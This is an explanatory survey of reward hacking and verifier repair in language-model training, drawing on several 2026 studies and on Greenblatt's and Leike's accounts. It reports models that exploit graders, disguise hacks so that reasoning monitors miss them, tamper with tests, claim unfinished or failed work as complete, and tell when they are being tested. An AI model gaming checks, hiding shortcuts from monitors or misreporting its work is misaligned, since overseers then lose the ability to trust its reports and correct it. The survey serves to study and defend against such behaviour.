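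When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against this verifier, the agent learned to exploit the search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message to the user. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex code. In the example they give, the message contained no useful information, but the verifier approved it. They stopped the exploit by adding a general check on message style. One repair was enough because the same check worked on every task.

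The Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. When a language model judged whole attempts without the verifier's exact checks, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. Exact checks evidently leave an AI judge much less room for error. But the labeled attempts came from agents running on various models, apparently none of them trained to satisfy the verifier, so the 99% doesn't show how accurate the verifier would remain if a model were trained against it.

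### Repair during training

Some shortcuts appear only after the model has trained for a while. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent describe a system that finds and fixes them without stopping the run. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts its tasks, and the current tests score every attempt as usual.
2. Detectors examine the attempts that passed. They look at what the code does, such as changing the tests, reading stored answers or interfering with the comparison between actual and expected results. They also rerun the code in a clean sandbox without the extra files.
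3. If a detector flags an attempt, the attempt keeps its reward, but its environment joins a queue for repair.
4. A second AI model, Qwen3-32B, writes a patch for the environment. It might make the test files read-only or move stored answers out of reach.
5. The system checks the patch at three gates. The patch must leave the task description and the scored tests intact. The flagged attempt must now fail. The reference solution and earlier unflagged solutions must still pass.
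6. If the patch passes all three gates, later training steps use the repaired environment. The system also tries the same repair on similar repositories.

Lu and colleagues reward even attempts that their system flags as hacks, because a penalty would teach the model to hide them. Suppose two attempts use the same shortcut and the monitor detects only one. If that attempt loses its reward, training makes the better-disguised one more likely. If both keep their reward, the disguise earns nothing extra. In one of their runs, a judge read the model's reasoning and code and penalized suspected hacks. The model went on loading stored answers but described this as "preheating" a cache, and the judge soon missed over 99% of hacks.

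Keeping the reward also makes false alarms almost harmless. An honest solution still gets its reward when a detector flags it. The attempted repair then fails because, if the tests treat all correct solutions alike, no patch can make a correct solution fail while the reference solution passes. Lu and colleagues counted 448 false alarms in two runs, and the gates rejected every resulting patch.

There is still some incentive to hide shortcuts, because one that no detector catches stays open and keeps earning reward. Over many steps, training can therefore favor shortcuts that the detectors miss. Lu and colleagues' proof covers only a single training step, and only the wording of the reasoning and comments.

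They tested the system in 20 controlled training runs of Qwen3-4B. The main runs lasted 160 steps and used 256 repositories in eight groups, each with its own kind of loophole. Beforehand, they had fine-tuned the model on 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking examples. The table gives the share of attempts that hacked over the whole run, and the share of 120 held-out tasks that the model really solved at least once in eight tries (Pass@8).

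| Method | Hacking during training | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads only code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from the execution detectors | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, one repository at a time | 37.2% | 20.8% |
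| Repair before training, copied to similar repositories | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, one repository at a time | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar repositories | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The model started with a Pass@8 of 24.2%. Training without intervention lowered that score slightly, while training with online repair nearly doubled it.

The timing of repairs made a large difference when the system didn't copy them to similar repositories. Before training, the repair agent could fix only 9 of the 256 repositories, because the attacks it relied on came from a model that hadn't yet learned the harder shortcuts. During training, the model's own exploits revealed the holes. Once the system copied repairs, repairing before training prevented hacking as well as repairing during it. Repairing during training scored five points higher on Pass@8, but the confidence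 intervals overlap widely, and on a single try the two were almost equal (19.7% and 19.3%). The 20 runs cover about 20 different setups, so the results also don't show how much a second run of the same setup would differ.

Copying patches between repositories worked unusually well here because 32 repositories shared each kind of loophole. Eleven patches written for specific repositories secured all 256 once they were copied. Repositories in real training sets may share fewer loopholes, in which case each patch would secure fewer of them.

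In this experiment, repairs could be delayed considerably and still keep hacking rare. Without intervention, hacking took off at around step 72. When Lu and colleagues delayed every repair by 50 steps, hacking over the run stayed below 0.4%. Starting repairs after the model had already learned to hack was much less effective, because it removed the opportunity to hack in training but not the model's tendency to do so. Within two steps, hacking on the repaired training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero, but the trained model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on unrepaired held-out tasks.

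Incomplete tests need a different detector, because nothing looks suspicious when the code runs. In one task, the two visible tests had inputs 3 and 7, and the correct output for both was 1. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The system runs several passing programs on new inputs. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the repair agent adds a test that takes its correct output from the reference solution. On 32 tasks with only two or three tests each, this reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. Programs that all make the same mistake won't disagree, so the system has to check their output against the task description.

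All of this involved a small model editing Python code in a single turn. Detectors have much more to monitor when an agent works for hours and uses outside services, and Lu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Penalties and filtering

Penalties can stop hacking too. Lu and colleagues used the same execution detectors to repair environments, to penalize hacking attempts, or to ignore them, and hacking nearly vanished in all three cases. Repair was better mainly because the model learned more.

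The penalties hurt learning because they also fell on valid solutions. The execution detectors denied reward to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, often because a correct but slow program timed out in the clean sandbox. The judge that read only code wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. By then hacks were so rare that it penalized about 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught.

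Filtering out tasks flagged for hacking tends to remove hard tasks first, because hacking appears sooner on them. Lu and colleagues found that, without intervention, early hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. Filtering also removes good tasks through false alarms. With 16 attempts per task and a 5% false-alarm rate, a task that the model solves honestly every time has a 56% chance of being flagged at least once. When the researchers removed every flagged task, only 5 of the 256 remained by step 55. Ignoring only the flagged attempts kept all the tasks, but 18.2% of the groups of attempts then provided no training signal.

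Wong and colleagues got much worse results from penalties on the LeetCode loophole. They tried two monitors, an AI judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at solving problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. A model trained without the loophole did far better.

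To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated others that made random errors. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and the monitor subtracted 3 points from every attempt it flagged. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack was worth 0.8 points on average, and an honest attempt was worth about 1.25, given the 35% pass rate when hacking usually began to rise sharply. Honest work was therefore worth more, as it should be above the threshold. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for a hack and 0.65 for honest work.

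Even so, the simulated 70% monitor did at least as well as the real ones, which had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, which the model can learn to exploit during training, whereas random errors give it nothing to learn. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern for errors in the verifier itself. This also limits the threshold's usefulness, because the same detector's c can start above the threshold and fall below it as the model changes.

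Four AI judges tested as monitors had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. With the strongest, GLM 5.1, the trained model solved 19.4% of held-out problems, compared with 12.7% with the original judge. Larger penalties had mixed effects. Small penalties failed to stop hacking, but doubling the penalty and scaling it with the monitor's suspicion score caused 40% of runs to degenerate into mostly wrong answers.

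The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Lu and colleagues' best detectors checked what the code did when it ran. A model can make a hack look different, but a hack that overwrites a test file still changes that file. Penalizing written reasoning is riskier. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model wrote less about hacking while signs of hacking became more common.

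### The case that repair never ends

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed verifier can keep up with an improving model. People can't fully state what they want, so every verifier only approximates it, and a stronger model is better at finding where the approximation fails. The team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as long as the model improves.

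The team wants verifiers that scale to large training runs, capture what users want, and resist exploitation, but finds that most existing methods achieve only two of these. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but cover little of what users want. AI judges also scale and cover more, but a stronger model can fool them. Human experts do well on the other two criteria, but can't grade millions of attempts.

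The team's training data show the limits of repairing environments in advance. The team had removed later versions of the code from project histories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The model still searched the history in 21.1% of attempts, but these passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). Attempts in which it tampered with the grading scripts passed only 41.5% of the time, so these known shortcuts no longer seemed to help. But in 4.3% of attempts, the model retrieved material related to the official solution, and these passed 72.3% of the time. This suggests that some shortcuts still worked after the repairs, though it is only a correlation, and solutions may be easier to find for easier tasks.

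The team therefore added a monitor that checks the commands, file accesses and network requests in each attempt and penalizes suspicious patterns. An AI reviewer periodically checks recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the patterns the monitor penalizes. The table shows the average effect on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
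| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. But the true improvement could be smaller than 20 points, because an attempt that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would be counted as clean in the first row.

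Adding more rules doesn't always repair a verifier either. For programs too large for ordinary tests, the team used an AI evaluator and revised its instructions several times. With the fourth version, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time. With the fifth, which had more detailed rules and prohibitions, it did so only 59.6% of the time.

These results support the claim that repair has to continue during training, but they don't show that developers are bound to lose. In both the Qwen and Tencent experiments, repeated repairs or updates kept known kinds of hacking below 1% while the models improved. Finding shortcuts is the harder problem. If no detector recognizes a shortcut, it doesn't matter how quickly the developer could have repaired it. By Moya and colleagues' proof, the record of attempts and rewards can't reveal such a shortcut by itself. Lu and colleagues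 had the advantage of knowing which loopholes they had built.

### Formal proof checkers

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can decide, for every other program, whether that program always gives the right answer. A formal proof checker avoids this problem by requiring the model to supply a proof. The proof may be extremely hard to find, but checking it is mechanical. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

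Formal proof checking rules out shortcuts that work on ordinary tests. Suppose the model has to prove that a sorting program works on every list. Adding a special case for the lists in the test suite doesn't help, because the theorem covers all lists. A persuasive explanation doesn't help either, because the kernel checks only the formal proof. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof. Invalid proofs therefore get no reward and can't outcompete honest attempts, even if those succeed only once in a thousand tries, though hard theorems may slow training down.

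The developer still has to protect the software around the kernel. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and users can add their own axioms. A grader that checks only whether the file compiles could accept a proof that relies on either. The grader should list the axioms that the proof uses and confirm that the model has proved the original theorem, not an easier one with the same name.

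The kernel can't check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant. If the specification for the sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the model can prove this easily. If the author adds that the output must contain the same values as the input, a program can still drop duplicates. The specification also has to require each value to appear the same number of times as in the input.

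Mathematics has the same problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model asked to prove or disprove it would get full reward for that one line. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Lean's conventions can also surprise people. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0.

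In all these cases, the proof is valid for the formal statement but doesn't solve the intended task, so V is 1 and U is 0. Such errors are rare if experts write and check each statement. They matter more if a developer uses a model to translate thousands of informal problems into Lean, because some wrong translations will be much easier to prove than the originals. If the model in training writes the statements as well as the proofs, it can always pass by choosing a mistranslation that is easy to prove. The threshold then applies again, and the catch rate is the fraction of mistranslations caught by whoever checks them.

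Developers can attack specifications much as Zeng and colleagues attacked their graders. They can try to prove that a program they know is wrong, such as the one that returns an empty list, meets the specification. They can also ask for an example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, since finding one shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other.

This is practical for sorting, where a correct specification takes a few lines and a person can check it carefully. It is much harder for `kernS`, because the author would first have to formally define every expression a user might type and what each should mean. Even a sorting program proven to meet its specification could be too slow to use, or so badly written that METR's maintainers would refuse to merge it.

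## Does progress on checkable work carry over to work that is hard to check?

Most of the evidence so far comes from work that a program can grade. People also want AI to do work that is harder to check, such as giving legal advice, planning a company's reorganization or judging whether a new model is safe to release. If a model that improves at coding also gets better at this work, and is as honest about it as it is about coding, then coding results are a sign of general progress. Otherwise, a good coding record is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

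A model's skill may carry over to work that is hard to check even if its honesty does not. Suppose training on code teaches a model to check its work before handing it in, and it then also checks the figures in a market analysis. The same training might teach it not to claim that failing tests passed, because a script catches that lie every time. But it may still not mention that it skipped half the sources for the market analysis, where no script would catch the omission.

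### Unfinished work presented as finished

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described such conduct in detail in April 2026. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 heavily, often letting agents work on their own for long periods. The agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished, made their results sound better than they were, and played down problems. On very hard tasks they also cheated without making it clear that they had, and on some kinds of task they did this well over half the time. Most of these problems occurred on work that was large, difficult, unlike ordinary programming or hard for a program to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on routine software to see much less of this.

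In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so he could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

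In another case, he asked a model to merge several agents' solutions to the same optimization problem. One solution owed its high score to blatant cheating. The model reported this as soon as he asked, but not before, and he had already wasted time tuning the merged version.

Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, although one setup came close. He let an agent stop only after it printed a sentence saying it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes printed the sentence when it was false. Having a second AI review the work helped, but a confident write-up could fool the reviewer. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of real progress. His fixes for particular problems solved about 80% of one and about half of another.

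Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. Suppose a research task has ten parts, and the grader can't examine them all closely. An attempt that visibly fails at the hardest part loses points, but one that skips it without reporting the omission may not. Training then reinforces both skipping the part and failing to report it. This is another case of verifier error, with a person or an AI judge as the verifier instead of a test suite. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to a jumble of learned habits rather than deliberate sabotage.

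If he is right, the overselling comes largely from bad grading of hard-to-check work, and better test suites for code won't fix it. Some people told him OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells less but is also less competent at loosely specified work. He suggests Anthropic may train more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make its models better at them but also more prone to overselling. That fits his explanation but rests on secondhand impressions. He also thinks models make little effort on purely conceptual or written work, probably for partly different reasons.

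His forecasts cover tasks as demanding for future models as his own tasks were for Opus. He gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they will be virtually gone. He thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on work that experts often disagree about and that is hardly easier to check than to do. The year ends in April 2027, and the problem had not disappeared by November 2026, when peralice found that numbers reported by Fable 5.2 didn't match its own code.

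Greenblatt's account is one user's experience, with no systematic counts and no comparison group. He pushed the models to their limits on unusual work. He also changed projects around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't compare the two versions cleanly. In many cases he couldn't tell whether a model was misleading him or had failed to understand. His hard-to-check tasks were often also very difficult, and models cheat more on difficult tasks even when a program grades the work. His experience therefore can't show how much of the problem comes from poor checking and how much from difficulty.

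### Changing the tasks and the reward separately

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how skill carries over. Developers usually train on mathematics with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model trained on people's preferences, so if one kind of training carries over better, either the tasks or the reward could be responsible. Yin and colleagues therefore varied the two separately.

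They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many fields (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward model scored the whole response and, unlike the verifiers, was not given a reference answer.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
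|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The chat columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. On Arena-Hard, training on mathematics with a verifier produced 71% of the gain that chat training did, and on AlpacaEval it produced 45%. Some of that gain probably came from the untrained model learning to answer requests at all.

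The gains then leveled off. General-Reasoner-4B, a model other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored about the same on chat (30.3% and 65.0%). Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with prompts from many fields. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model matters more when good responses can differ in more than the final answer.

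Skill carried over more fully from chat to checkable work than the other way. Chat training, without reference answers, led to about the same scores on MATH500 and HumanEval as mathematics training. The order of training also mattered. Training the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but hardly changed its Arena-Hard score.

The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter model. With a different AI judge, chat training's lead over mathematics training on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. The models were small and answered in a single turn, so the results may not hold for agents.

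A more basic problem with using this as evidence about hard-to-check work is that a judge may prefer an answer that isn't better. The reward model and the judge may both favor the confident, complete-looking answers that Greenblatt complains about. The chat-trained model kept its lead after a correction for length and formatting, but that kind of correction can't show whether its answers were more accurate.

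### Agents trained on office work

Surge AI, which ran the earlier study of transfer between coding benchmarks, also ran two experiments on professional work outside programming. The first to appear, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained an agent to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent had 23 tools and a database of more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, products and warranty policies.

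Some of this work, such as writing to a customer about a shipment, is hard for an ordinary program to grade, so experts wrote a rubric for each task listing specific things a good response must do. One criterion might be pointing out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. An AI judge decided which criteria the final response met, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

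After one pass through 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, improved its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. To pass a task, it had to meet every criterion. Mehta and colleagues argue that narrow, factual criteria make the judge reliable, but they don't report how often it agrees with people.

In the other experiment, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used 363 tasks with spreadsheets, documents, calendars and similar tools, and graded them with programs that inspect the final files. They first trained their model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, then trained it with reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

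| Test | After customer support training | After office training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks of the same kind | 25.4% → 36.8% | 10.0% → 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many applications) | 18.8% → 25.6% | 22.2% → 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 68.7% → 76.1%, retail only | 54.8% → 60.1% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 91.0% → 95.5%, parallel calls only | 55.7% → 59.2% |
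| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Not tested | 20.5% → 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | Not tested | 44.9% → 47.7% |

A habit of checking seems to be part of what carried over. The office-trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5% before that training. On a library task, the original model read back its own partial list of 44 books and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing. This made its work more thorough and kept it from falsely claiming to be finished.

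That example suggests that skill and honesty can improve together, but the study didn't measure honesty, and its reward might have worked against honesty. An attempt that met none of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 for making several tool calls, using different tools and ending normally. Mehta and colleagues added this credit because the model rarely succeeded at first, and they acknowledge that it may explain some of the improvement in starting and finishing tasks. It also rewards the model for looking busy, which is close to the grading that Greenblatt blames for overselling.

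Each experiment trained one model once. Neither compared its training tasks with simpler or less realistic ones, so the reason for the transfer is uncertain. Both measured transfer on benchmarks with settled standards of success. The experiments are good evidence that skills can transfer between kinds of digital work, but weaker evidence about work where nobody can write down the right answer. Even Corecraft's rubrics depend on an expert who knows what the customer's order and the company's policies imply.

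### One model, two pictures of its conduct

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike argued that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, increasingly looks solvable. Leike leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Several models from early 2025 had worried him, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often hacked tests, and o3, which often lied. He feared that more reinforcement learning would make such behavior worse, but Anthropic's later models improved.

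Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One AI model puts the model under test in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a second model judges how it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. He says simple additions to the training data reduced one family of misconduct to essentially zero.

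Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models that Greenblatt found misleading. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the audits and Greenblatt's projects gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. A shutdown scenario may show whether a model will harm people to protect itself, but it won't show whether the model mentions the parts of a long research project that it skipped. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic has partly overfitted to its own measures. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, chat-style safety training fixed a model's behavior only in chat-like tests, which is another reason not to assume that good behavior in one setting carries over to others.

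Models aren't reliably honest about coding either, at least when the task is impossible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of attempts. A program can catch these false claims, so a developer can at least train against them. If a model skips part of a literature review, someone has to notice the omission before a developer can train against it.

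### Three kinds of research

Safety research is partly hard to check, and AI companies hope to automate much of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate the results. The last column gives examples.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a clear metric improved | Raising the share of prompt injections that a model resists |
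| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether reward hacking leads to sabotage |
| Conceptual research | Mostly think and argue about it | Judging whether an argument that a future AI will be safe is sound |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating it. They have a much weaker record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, which he treats as typical conceptual fields. But he thinks automated experiments could help with conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on how models behave when they move from tasks that people grade well to ones they grade badly. People would then have better grounds for trusting a model's conceptual work, even where they can't judge each result.

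Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that poor evaluation slows other research, so companies that want AI to do biology or improve their own models will have to solve parts of the same problem. But the solutions may come too late if AI development speeds up first.

In a post on X in April 2026, Leike acknowledged that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste, a sense of which questions and results matter. So his team gave its automated weak-to-strong researcher a problem with a numerical score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in such research to move from running experiments to designing good measures.

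In the January post, Leike also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable labels don't benefit much from reasoning, so its methods have little to improve.

Leike still thinks the goal is achievable, because people only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence directly. This AI's work would be at a human level and in their own field, so they could understand it. If it lacked taste, it could try many ideas, discard the dull results and repeat the promising experiments. He says decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would help greatly even if people kept making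 those decisions.

### Building proxies for fuzzy work

The disagreement is largely about whether people can make a fuzzy task checkable without losing what matters. Leike points out that researchers have already done this for several problems, using the PGR score for weak-to-strong training, automated audits for released models and automated attacks for safeguards. For other areas, he suggests writing a careful rubric, letting AI researchers optimize against it, and revising it until it is hard enough to hack that they produce something interesting. Corecraft shows that training on a rubric can work in a modest case. A rubric for research wouldn't need to be perfect, as long as people examined the best results before relying on them.

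Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reply that this depends on the fuzzy task. People can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. On other tasks their judgment is systematically wrong, and a rubric based on it would build the same mistake into the reward. Training on that reward would remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they are least likely to catch. AI systems doing research may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

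Scientists have often recovered from shared errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't always count on such corrections, because researchers may discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous AI. Leike, by contrast, expects automated researchers to emerge through small improvements to existing models, so that developers can adapt their safeguards along the way.

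Even good proxies are hard to combine. Suppose a developer has five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss the model, perhaps because it can tell it is being tested. The chance that all five miss it is then slightly over 5%, about 5,000 times higher, and adding twenty more tests with the same flaw wouldn't bring it below 5%. Checking the tests one at a time won't expose the problem, because each may be as accurate as the developer thinks. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make shared flaws more common, since the AIs doing the research will share training data and often parameters.

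Optimists can reduce the overlap by using different methods and models from different companies, and by having people review the most important results. But someone still has to estimate how much overlap remains, which is another fuzzy task.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. One is to train on tasks that people can grade and predict how the model will do on the rest. Researchers could test these predictions on questions that look hard to check but that they can answer with great effort. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by splitting it into smaller claims or having two models debate it. Splitting doesn't easily reveal flaws that the claims share, because each claim can look sound by itself.

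Greenblatt told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But he expects much of this to break down once models are far more capable than people. Leike calls today's alignment work "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

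Companies have a commercial reason to fix overselling, because customers dislike paying for unfinished work. Greenblatt thinks the benefit to safety research depends on how they fix it. Better grading of particular commercial tasks may do little for conceptual safety work. General methods that lead models to behave well on tasks nobody can grade would help much more. But he doubts that most of these methods would work on a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers.
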